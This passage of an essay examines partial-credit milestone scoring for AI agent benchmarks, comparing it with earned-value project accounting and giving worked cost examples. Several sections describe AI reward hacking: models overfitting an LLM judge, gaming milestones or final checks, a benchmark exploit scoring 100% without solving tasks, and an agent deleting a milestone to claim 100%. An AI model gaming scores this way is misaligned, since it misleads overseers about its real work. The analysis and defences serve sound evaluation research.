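Another approach is to use partial credit only at the start of training. *ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model on maths problems that it had failed to solve in 64 attempts each. Because a reward for correct answers would have taught it almost nothing, an LLM judge scored each attempt's progress from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a reference solution that the small model never saw.

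In one version, the judge scores the attempt after each section, and the model's reward is the change in score. The model gains nothing by making progress and then undoing it, much as with potential-based rewards. But at this stage the judge's score is the only reward, so the guarantee Ng and colleagues proved doesn't apply, and the model could still learn to write whatever the judge overrates. Xiang and colleagues gave zero to any attempt that exceeded the length limit, because otherwise the model could raise its reward by writing more and more.

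Training used the judge for the first 230 steps, then rewarded only correct final answers for another 500. This worked better than rewarding only correct final answers from the start. Any trick that had raised the judge's score without helping to solve problems would no longer have been rewarded in the second stage. The main experiments used single models on maths problems, so it is unclear how well the approach would work for teams that use tools.

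### Defences

The surest defence is to check the work itself and ignore claims about it. In a Federal Highway Administration example, an agency building an embankment invites contractors to distort their prices if it pays for a roller by the hour and water by the gallon. It does better to pay for each cubic yard of compacted embankment. Similarly, a benchmark can check that a payment is in the database and give no credit for a message announcing it. This also avoids relying on logs, which often don't show what is wrong with a finished file.

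Designers can also limit how much a contractor or an AI system can gain by gaming the milestones. The highway agency suggests capping the payment for moving equipment to the site, an early item that contractors tend to overprice. TheAgentCompany's scoring has a similar effect, because a run that doesn't finish the task always scores below 0.5.

Hiding the milestones from agents, as MAC-Bench does, also helps. But bidders for American public contracts are entitled to know how the agency will judge them, and agents need similar information for their scores to mean anything. Some tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct solutions because they required a function name that the task never mentioned. A designer can keep the checks secret as long as each one follows from a requirement in the task. Even then, agents trained for long enough will probably learn from the rewards which steps earn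 credit.

Audits can increase deception, as Keil and colleagues found in several cases among state government managers. When the managers tried to mislead the auditors, the auditors scrutinized them more closely, which made the managers more defensive. Training could produce a similar cycle in AI agents, though they presumably don't resent auditors. If developers penalize every trick the auditors catch, the remaining tricks will be the ones auditors miss. Keeping some audits out of training would at least show whether this is happening.

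Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong rewards, and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weak rewards. Only a team can use this remedy, because it requires dividing the tasks. A developer could train the agent that writes code on whether the tests pass, without giving the reviewer that reward, so that the reviewer gains nothing by approving the code. Nobody seems to have tested this on agent teams.

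### Gaming the finished result

Supporters of milestones can reply that final-outcome scores are gamed too. The South Carolina teacher gave away answers to statewide tests of basic skills, and one exploit scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving any task.

Suppose each check has a 5% chance of containing a loophole. With a single final check, an agent has a 5% chance of being able to get the whole score dishonestly. With 14 equally weighted milestones, the chance of at least one loophole is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%, but each loophole is worth only a fourteenth of the score. On average, an agent can get 5% of the score dishonestly in both cases.

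In training, though, an agent can exploit a loophole only after coming across it. A weak agent may reach an early milestone thousands of times before it first gets near the end of the task, so it will probably find the small loopholes in the early milestones first. A loophole in the final check may take longer to find, but it does more harm once found, because it earns the full score and leaves the agent nothing to gain from doing the work.

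## Milestone lists when agents choose their own route

A milestone list can give an agent credit for work it hasn't done if the agent games it, but it can also deny credit to an agent that finishes the work by a better route. Suppose a team of agents has to prepare a client's tax summary, and the designer expects it to open three files, which cover income, capital gains and dividends. The five milestones, worth one point each, are opening each of the three files, reporting the right totals and using the required format. If the team finds a ledger that already combines the three files and produces a perfect summary from that, it scores only two out of five because it never opened the files.

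The milestone list is written for one way of doing the job. AgentBoard dealt with this by editing some problems until only one sequence of steps could reach the goal. That is practical in a small text world, but nobody can rule out every alternative route in an office full of files and databases.

### How projects revise their plans

Projects often depart from their plans, and managers usually respond by formally changing the baseline. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed the managers of 180 projects, chosen at random from 778 major federal computer projects, for *Information Technology* (2008). It estimated that 48% of such projects had changed their baseline, and that 51% of those had done so at least twice. The most common reasons were changes in what the project had to deliver (55%) and changes in funding (44%).

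GAO expects an agency to have a policy on when a new baseline is justified and how to develop one. The policy should also require someone to validate the new baseline, managers to review it and staff to document the decisions. None of the 24 agencies had a policy that fully met this standard.

A shortcut changes the route but not the product, so it may not require a new baseline. A work breakdown structure lists parts of the product, so a builder who finds a faster way to put up the walls still earns the full budget for them. The tax team lost credit because three of its five milestones were steps in the work rather than parts of the summary.

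Managers can also limit detailed planning to the near term. *Beyond backlogs and burndowns* (Nikravan and Forman, 2010) describes a team of ten developers with 33 features to build in five four-week iterations. The work for the current iteration was fixed, but the customer could refine and reorder everything after it. Nikravan and Forman applied earned value, which critics had argued can't work without fixed requirements, by setting the planned value separately for each iteration and moving unfinished features to a later one. They still measured overruns against the cost estimate agreed at the start, because the customer and the contractor had to share any overrun.

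### Earning value by finished features

AgileEVM is a version of earned value for software teams that work in short iterations. The team keeps a backlog, a list of features in order of priority, and estimates the size of each feature in points. Under the 0/100 rule, a feature earns all its points when the customer accepts it and none before then, so the developers are free to build it however they like.

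Sulaiman and Smits, in *Measuring Integrated Progress on Agile Software Development Projects*, give the example of an online shop with a budget of $175,000, four planned iterations and a backlog of 200 points. After one iteration, the team has spent $65,000 and finished three features worth 40 points:

- planned value = 1/4 × $175,000 = $43,750
- earned value = 40/200 × $175,000 = $35,000
- schedule performance index (SPI) = 35,000/43,750 = 0.80
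- cost performance index (CPI) = 35,000/65,000 = 0.54

At this rate the shop will cost about $325,000, which is 86% over budget. (Sulaiman and Smits put the overrun at 47%, apparently because they subtracted the CPI from 1.)

In AgileEVM, the customer can add or remove features after every iteration, and the team recalculates the figures from the new backlog. Suppose the customer now drops PayPal payments and confirmation emails, worth 20 points each, and keeps the same budget. The team has then finished 40 of 160 points, or 25%, so its SPI rises to 1.00 and its CPI to 0.67. The project now counts as on schedule, although the team has done no more work. The customer may have had good reasons for dropping the features, but the new figures don't show that the team was behind.

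### When a new baseline hides a failure

American weapons programmes had the same problem on a larger scale. Under the Nunn-McCurdy law, the Pentagon must tell Congress when a programme's cost per unit rises too far. Until 2006 the limit was 15% above the current baseline, and a new baseline reset the measured growth to zero. A programme could therefore let its cost per unit grow by 14% three times, adopting a new baseline after each rise, and end up 48% above the original plan (1.14³ = 1.48) without reaching the limit.

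Congress then added a second limit of 30% above the original baseline. The Department of Defense says Congress did this to stop programmes from changing their baselines just before they reached 15%. The original baseline can change only after a much larger overrun, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*. Both limits were still in force in June 2025, when the Service published *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act*.

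The choice of baseline can matter a lot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Resetting the Baseline* describes a Pentagon report in which two programmes were more than 25% above their current baselines, while 36 had exceeded their original ones. The two counts may use different thresholds, so the comparison is rough.

Benchmark designers who learn of a valid shortcut after publication are in a similar position (the parallel is an inference). If they rewrite the milestone list, new systems will score higher than old ones for the same work. They can avoid this by rescoring saved runs and publishing results under both lists. Letting agents revise their own list during a run would be riskier, since a team that couldn't produce the required format could delete the milestone for it and report 100%. Evaluators would need to keep the original list and score the run against it as well.

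### Scoring the shortcut

The simplest way for benchmark designers to avoid penalising a shortcut is to check only the final state, whatever order the agent worked in, as OSWorld 2.0 does. This removes the three file-opening milestones, because opening a file leaves no trace in the finished summary.

Another option is to credit earlier milestones retroactively when the final result is correct. Milsom (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, does this in some of the benchmark's 12 finance tasks, including the one that the tax summary here is based on. A program checks the run's log for signs that the agent opened the source files, but if the finished report is fully correct, the agent gets that point even without them. Milsom wanted to avoid penalising agents for gaps in the log, but the rule also gives the point to agents that took a shortcut. In AgentWorld, Shu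 and colleagues go further and give every successful run a partial score of 100%.

Designers can also write broader milestones, such as "The team obtained the client's income, gains and dividends", and have an LLM judge decide whether a run reached them. Or they can draw a graph with alternative branches, so that opening the ledger earns the same three points as opening the three files. ToolSandbox's graph lets an agent take some steps in either order, but an alternative branch would also let it skip steps.

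The table shows the shortcut's score under each method. It also includes two runs that failed because the summary had the wrong column headings. In one run the team used the ledger, and in the other the team opened the three files.

| Scoring method | Ledger, correct summary | Ledger, wrong headings | Three files, wrong headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Final state only | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
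| Retroactive credit | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Broad milestones, accurate judge | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Graph that includes the ledger | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Graph that omits the ledger | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Under the fixed list, the team that succeeded scores half as much as a team that failed. Retroactive credit corrects this, but it doesn't correct the scores of teams that take a shortcut and then fail. The two failed teams made the same mistake at the same point, yet one scores 0.20 and the other 0.80. This is a serious weakness because partial scores are mainly meant for comparing failed runs.

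Checking only the final state gives the two failures the same score, but it gives no credit for preparation. A team that opened all three files and then ran out of turns would score zero, compared with 0.60 under the fixed list. Broad milestones keep some of that credit, but they depend on the judge and make it harder to tell where a run went wrong. Milsom uses a judge only for chat messages and checks files and figures with ordinary programs.

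The graph gives the most sensible scores in the table, provided the designer thought of the ledger. Each alternative route takes more expert time to write and test, and a route the designer didn't foresee scores no better than it would under the fixed list. Designers could add branches as they find new routes in real runs, but every addition changes the baseline.

A team that takes a shortcut can also get full marks it doesn't deserve. If the ledger was an unchecked draft that happened to have the right totals, the team was lucky, and no method based only on the summary could detect this. Running the task again with an error in the ledger would show whether the team checks its sources.

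None of these methods should excuse a team from a step that matters in its own right. Opening the income file is only a way to get the right totals, so a team that gets them another way can skip it. In the supplier-payment example, the manager's approval is a safeguard, so the team needs it even if the payment is correct. Designers who use retroactive credit therefore have to mark which milestones it can cover.

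Finally, a designer can dictate the route in the instructions. Milsom wrote a brief and a detailed version of each task. For a task that compares a trust's records with its legal deed, the brief version names the files and the output but leaves the method open, while the detailed version lists five steps and forbids downloading the same file twice. Detailed instructions generally helped agents reach more milestones and complete more tasks. They also make the milestone list match the agent's route more closely, but the benchmark then measures how well an agent follows a plan rather than whether it can find one.

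### Whether a plan written by people helps

Scoring agents against a plan written by people would do less harm if such plans were reliably better than what agents improvise. AgentWorld provides a small test of whether they are. Its teams without messages succeeded on 22.9% of the tasks, and the rate fell to 17.6% when Shu and colleagues also gave each agent a shared plan written by people and its own part to carry out.

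Shu and colleagues suggest that agents that can't communicate can't check on their teammates or repair the plan when one of its assumptions fails. An agent with a plan may then wait for materials that never arrive, while an agent without one reacts to what it sees.

The explanation is plausible, but the difference is small. Like the single-agent test, these two probably used the 35-task subset. The rates match 8 successes in 35 tasks and 6 in 34, with one run apparently missing, so the gap may be only two tasks. The standard error of the gap is about 10 percentage points, roughly twice the gap, so the plan may have hurt, helped or made no difference. The researchers also didn't test a plan with communication allowed, so the results don't show whether agents benefit from a plan they can revise.

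Evidence from single agents suggests that plans help. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) gave agents in a customer-service benchmark either a plan written for the task or the same number of shuffled words from the shop's policy. Across 265 matched pairs of runs, the plan raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 1.2 to 13.4. The gain was 13.0 points on the more complex tasks and 2.1 on the simpler ones. However, the records don't show whether the person or system that wrote the plans had seen the solutions. If so, the plans may have given away part of the answer.

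These agents could talk to the customer and look things up as they went, so they could adapt when the plan didn't fit. *MECoBench* (2026) looks at plans that agents make themselves, in teams that move around and handle objects. Success rates were higher in runs where agents told one another their plans, by 4.6 points in one type of task and 16.9 in another. Better teams may share their plans more, so this doesn't prove that sharing caused the success.

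### Credit for turning back

A team that chooses its own route will sometimes choose badly and have to turn back. *Alignment-Process-Outcome* (Li, Zhu and Narechania, 2026) argues that scoring the reversal as failure discourages useful exploration. It represents a task as a disk, with the problem at the centre and finished solutions around the edge. Distance from the centre is progress, and direction determines which solution the team will reach. Turning back loses distance but can let the team head for a better solution. A team that agrees on everything may go straight to a mediocre one.

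They argue that a system that penalises every retreat will give less weight to members who propose alternatives. They would prefer to record abandoned attempts so that the team can reuse them. They don't test this conceptual argument with an experiment.

*MECoBench* reports that runs in which agents corrected one another made more progress but succeeded less often. A designer who looked only at success might wrongly conclude that turning back is harmful and discourage corrections, but agents probably make more corrections when a run is already going wrong.

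If evaluators instead gave credit for every new file, tool or idea, a team could score well by exploring until its turns ran out. Milsom found that brief instructions encouraged agents to explore but often led them to wander between tools, download files again and deliver only part of the work. Li and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding exploration alone can produce good process scores but results that miss the goal. They want evaluators to report the quality of the result, the efficiency of the work and the shape of the route together.

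A milestone score can avoid penalizing a team for turning back without rewarding it for doing so. Suppose a team reaches three of five milestones, abandons that approach and has reached two on a new one when it hits the step limit. AgentBoard's rule, which keeps the highest share reached at any point, gives 0.60, and a check of the final state gives 0.40. If the new approach succeeds, both give 1.00 and deduct nothing for the detour. A team that runs out of steps while exploring scores higher under AgentBoard's rule, but so does a team that ruins its own work. Neither rule gives credit for the detour itself, so exploring raises the score only if the team finds a better route before the step limit.

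## An earned-value account of a multi-agent run

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an earned-value account of an agent team's run. However, people do ask agents to calculate earned value for ordinary projects. In *Project control is not a language task*, arikanatakan warns that agents tend to forecast the finish date from the schedule performance index (SPI), which drifts back to 1 on late projects.

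Some researchers have adopted parts of the method. El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, converts the size of a planned software feature into an expected number of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. This estimate could serve as a budget, but El-Ramly leaves the conversion rates blank until someone collects the data. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes tracking tokens per accepted change and the cost of rejected changes. Liu and Li keep separate accounts of a run's cost and contribution, but they compare the run with a cheaper alternative, not with a plan.

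The study closest to an earned-value account is *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a software company with five agents as product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and tester. It scored each team by the share of six required functions that worked, then divided this by the cost of the team's tokens. This partial score per dollar can rank teams, but without a budget it can't show whether a team cost more than it should have.

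### A plan for three agents

The following example is invented. Three agents have to add discount codes to an online shop. One writes the server code and one writes the checkout page. The third, the integrator, first writes down how the two parts should communicate and later joins them. The team has 20 rounds and a budget of 1 million tokens, which the developer estimated from earlier runs. The team may exceed the token budget, but the run ends after round 20.

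| Milestone | Agent | Budget (thousand tokens) | Due by round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written interface between the two parts | Integrator | 100 | 4 |
| Server code passes its own tests | Server agent | 300 | 10 |
| Checkout page passes its own tests | Page agent | 300 | 14 |
| Whole shop passes the final test | Integrator | 300 | 20 |

Each milestone earns its full budget when its check passes and nothing before then. Actual cost (AC) includes every token spent so far, even on unfinished milestones.

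Two teams attempt the task. In the cautious team, the server agent and the page agent spend many tokens working out what should happen if a customer changes the basket after entering a code. The fast team never discusses this. Its server calculates the discount once, when the customer enters the code, but its page relies on the server to recalculate it after every change. Both parts pass their own tests. The final test changes a basket and gets the wrong price. The integrator fixes one case, breaks another and runs out of rounds.

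| Team and time | PV | AC | EV | CPI | SPI | Forecast total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, round 10 | 400 | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1,250 |
| Fast, round 10 | 400 | 560 | 700 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 800 |
| Cautious, round 20 (passes) | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 1.00 | Finished |
| Fast, round 20 (fails) | 1,000 | 1,400 | 700 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 2,000 |

The forecast divides the total budget by the cost performance index (CPI).

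### Reading the two accounts

Halfway through, both indices favour the team that will fail. Managers also use a to-complete index, which is the efficiency a team needs from now on to finish within its budget:

to-complete index = (total budget − EV) / (total budget − AC)

For the cautious team this is 600/500, or 1.20, well above its CPI of 0.80. According to PMI (2026), the professional body for project managers, such a gap means that the team probably can't meet its target without changing its plan. That is true here, since the cautious team ends 15% over budget. The fast team needs an efficiency of only 300/440, or 0.68. A developer who used these figures to decide which run to stop would stop the cautious team's, the only one that was going to succeed.

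Real agents can produce this pattern. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues gave the tester's role to a weaker model, the team completed less of the project but wrote more code per token and cost less. The weak tester sent less work back to the engineer.

The fast team's trouble becomes visible only after the halfway point. If its integrator uses tokens at a steady rate, AC reaches 980 by round 15 while EV is still 700, so CPI has dropped to 0.71. SPI is 1.00 because the planned value for that round is also 700. A developer who watched CPI could stop the run and save 420,000 tokens, or tell all three agents to recheck the interface. PMI sees this early warning as the main purpose of the method, because managers can still act on it. A benchmark scores the fast team only after the run is over, and by then the earned-value account adds only the number of tokens used to the partial score of 0.70.

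The last forecast in the table is also misleading. It implies that the fast team would finish with another 600,000 tokens, but nothing in the run supports that.

Splitting the account by agent doesn't show which agent was at fault either. If the fast team's server agent used 220,000 tokens, its page agent 240,000 and its integrator 940,000, their CPIs are 1.36, 1.25 and 0.11. The integrator did write an incomplete interface, but its CPI would be just as low if it had written a perfect one and the server agent had ignored it.

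A stricter crediting rule would help only partly. If each part earned half its budget for passing its own tests and the other half when the whole shop passed, the fast team's final partial score would drop from 0.70 to 0.40. But the fast team would still lead at halfway, having earned 400 to the cautious team's 250. An early milestone that sends one changed basket through both parts would help more, because it tests whether the parts work together, which the other milestones leave untested.

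Small differences in CPI may only reflect ordinary variation in cost between runs. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the most expensive runs generally cost about twice as much as the cheapest on the same coding problem, and El-Ramly cites differences of up to 30 times. If ordinary runs differ in cost by up to a factor of two, centered on the budget, their CPIs will range from about 0.71 to 1.41, which includes both teams' halfway figures.

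The developer also has to record which milestone each token was used for, which few companies could do today. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) studied 404 engineers at one company and found that token use was only about a fifth higher in weeks when an engineer made twice the usual number of code changes. Engineers also used agents for research and planning. The study recommends keeping records that link each agent session to a task.

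### What a completed task costs on OSWorld 2.0

Published benchmark results rarely allow a full account, but some allow the cost half of one. *SkillJuror* (2026) divides the cost of all attempts, including the failures, by the number that passed. For averages, this means

cost per completed task = average cost per run / completion rate

and, by the same reasoning,

cost per unit of partial score = average cost per run / average partial score

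The table applies both formulas to the *OSWorld 2.0* runs in which agents could make several tool calls per step.

| Model | Cost per run | Cost per completed task | Cost per unit of partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $72.40 | $351 | $132 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $33.60 | $185 | $69 |
| GPT-5.5 | $25.50 | $196 | $52 |

Opus 4.7 is the cheapest per completed task, and GPT-5.5 is the cheapest per unit of partial score. GPT-5.5 completed 14 tasks, and one more would have erased Opus 4.7's lead by lowering GPT-5.5's cost per completed task to about $184. GPT-5.5's lead is more secure because the two models' partial scores are almost equal and its runs cost 24% less.

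If every task had the same budget, CPI would be that budget divided by the cost per unit of partial score. If that budget were $80, as a skilled person might charge, the three models' CPIs would be 0.61, 1.16 and 1.55. A project manager would be pleased with GPT-5.5's 1.55, but the model left 87% of the tasks unfinished. Two half-finished tasks add as much to the partial score as one finished task, even if neither is ever completed.

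An average cost per completion also doesn't show the cost of the next one. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists costs for Opus 4.7 under three step limits, where each step is one tool call.

| Step limit | Cost of all 108 runs | Tasks completed | Average cost per completed task | Cost of each additional completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | $1,030 | 5 | $206 | – |
| 300 | $2,470 | 14 | $176 | $160 |
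| 500 | $3,870 | 15 | $258 | $1,400 |

Raising the limit to 500 added one completed task for $1,400, although the average cost per completed task was still only $258. Raising GPT-5.5's limit from 150 to 300 added about $870 in spending and no completed tasks. *The Retry Tax* (2026) draws the same distinction between marginal and average cost for repeated attempts, where only the tasks that failed earlier are tried again.

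As the limit rose, Opus 4.7's progress per step held steady, but its progress per dollar fell by about a third, from 2.1 points of partial score to 1.4. A CPI calculated in steps would not show this drop. Later steps cost more, probably because the agent sends its growing history to the model with every request.

The system with the lowest cost per completed task may complete very few tasks. MiniMax M3 cost about $52 per completed task and $11 per unit of partial score, less than any other model in the first table on both measures, but it completed only five of the 108 tasks. A buyer can't get the other 103 done by paying $52 for each. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) accounts for this by dividing cost by success rate separately for each problem, so a problem the model never solves has an infinite cost. *Efficient Agents* (2025) later applied the measure to agents.

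Newer systems are cheaper. Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) gives figures for the company's own agent, Sai, that work out to $56 per completed task and $22 per unit of partial score. The same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol gives $115 and $43. Simular calls Sai's partial score of 73.0% a "success rate", although Sai completed only 28.25% of the tasks, so a reader could mistake the $22 for the cost of a completed task. Yutori's *Navigator n2* (2026) reports an even lower cost of $1.46 per run for a partial score of 65.2%, or $2.24 per unit. It gives no completion rate, so readers can't calculate its cost per completed task.

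For a company that uses agents, all these figures are too low because they leave out people's time and the damage from undetected faults. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) recommends measuring the total cost per delivered feature, including bugs that reach customers. On that measure, a failed run that looks finished costs more than one that stops and asks for help.

### Weights from the chance of success

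A project's weights come from a budget that somebody had to defend before the work started, but benchmark weights don't. For OSWorld 2.0, two people judged whether each task's milestones had "balanced weights".

Another difference gives benchmark designers an option that project managers lack. A shipyard builds a particular ship once. An evaluator who has saved an agent team's files at a milestone can restart the run from there 20 times and count how often it succeeds. The weight of a milestone can then be the amount by which it raises the chance of success:

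weight = chance of success after the milestone − chance of success before it

Suppose many runs of the discount-code task give these results.

| Point in the run | Chance of passing the final test | Weight | Share of all weight | Share of token budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | – | – | – |
| Interface written | 0.25 | 0.05 | 6% | 10% |
| Server code passes | 0.50 | 0.25 | 31% | 30% |
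| Checkout page passes | 0.90 | 0.40 | 50% | 30% |
| Final test passes | 1.00 | 0.10 | 13% | 30% |

The weights add up to 0.80 because the team already had a 0.20 chance of success at the start. Joining the parts takes 30% of the tokens but earns only 13% of the credit, since most teams that get that far succeed. If the teams had built the page before the server, the weights of those two milestones would still total 0.65 but might be split differently.

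With these weights, the fast team would score 0.70 out of 0.80, or 88%, which overstates its progress even more than the 70% it earned from budgeted costs. This is because the weights describe the average team that reaches the third milestone, and this team is worse off than average.

Restarting from the fast team's own files would be more informative. Suppose the team's chance of success was 0.50 after the server code, but only six of 20 restarts from round 10 pass, a chance of 0.30. Completing the page would then have earned −0.20, even though the page passed all its tests. The evaluator would have found the mismatch halfway through the run, when the rest of the account looked excellent.

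But this kind of account can't give a failed run lasting credit. When the run fails, its chance of success drops to 0, so the changes add up to 0 − 0.20 = −0.20 however far the team got. The credit cancels for the same reason as in potential-based rewards. An evaluator who wants to rank failed runs has to use the fixed weights or stop the account before the run ends.

### The price of restarting

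If the agents kept to their budgets, one continuation from each of the four points before the final test would use 2.8 million tokens (1,000 + 900 + 600 + 300 thousand). Twenty from each point would use 56 million tokens, as much as 56 complete runs. If OSWorld 2.0 tasks followed the same pattern at Opus 4.7's price of $33.60 per run, estimating weights for all 108 tasks this way would cost about $203,000, compared with about $3,600 for running each task once.

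Even then, the smaller weights would be little better than guesses. With 20 continuations from each point, the standard error of a weight is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/20 + p₂(1 − p₂)/20)

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of success before and after the milestone. This comes to about 0.13 for both the interface and the checkout page. The page's weight of 0.40 is three times its standard error, but the interface's 0.05 could easily be zero. Reducing the interface's standard error to 0.025 would take about 560 continuations from each of the two points, or more than a billion tokens. Evaluators could combine small milestones to avoid measuring such weights, and they need to measure each task only once if they use the same weights for every team.

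Some training methods, such as C3, already use continuations. Another, IPR, which Liu and Li describe, tries different actions at points within a run and estimates how well each turns out. As with C3, an exact restart requires more than the log, so an evaluator would also have to save the agents' memories and the shop's files.

The weights also depend on which system continues the run. Suppose a strong system succeeds 80% of the time from the start and 82%, 88% and 98% of the time after the first three milestones. The four weights are then 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.02. If a weak system succeeds 0%, 0%, 2% and 10% of the time from the same points, the weights are 0, 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90.

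If each team continued its own runs, a milestone would therefore be worth different amounts to different teams. Evaluators can avoid this by having one reference system continue every team's work and publishing the system's name and version with the weights. This would favour teams whose notes and code the reference system can follow, which may be fair. But the weights would need replacing as models improve. Every milestone has a weight of zero if the reference system always succeeds from the start. If it never succeeds until the work is finished, the last milestone gets all the weight, and the milestone score is the same as the final-outcome score.
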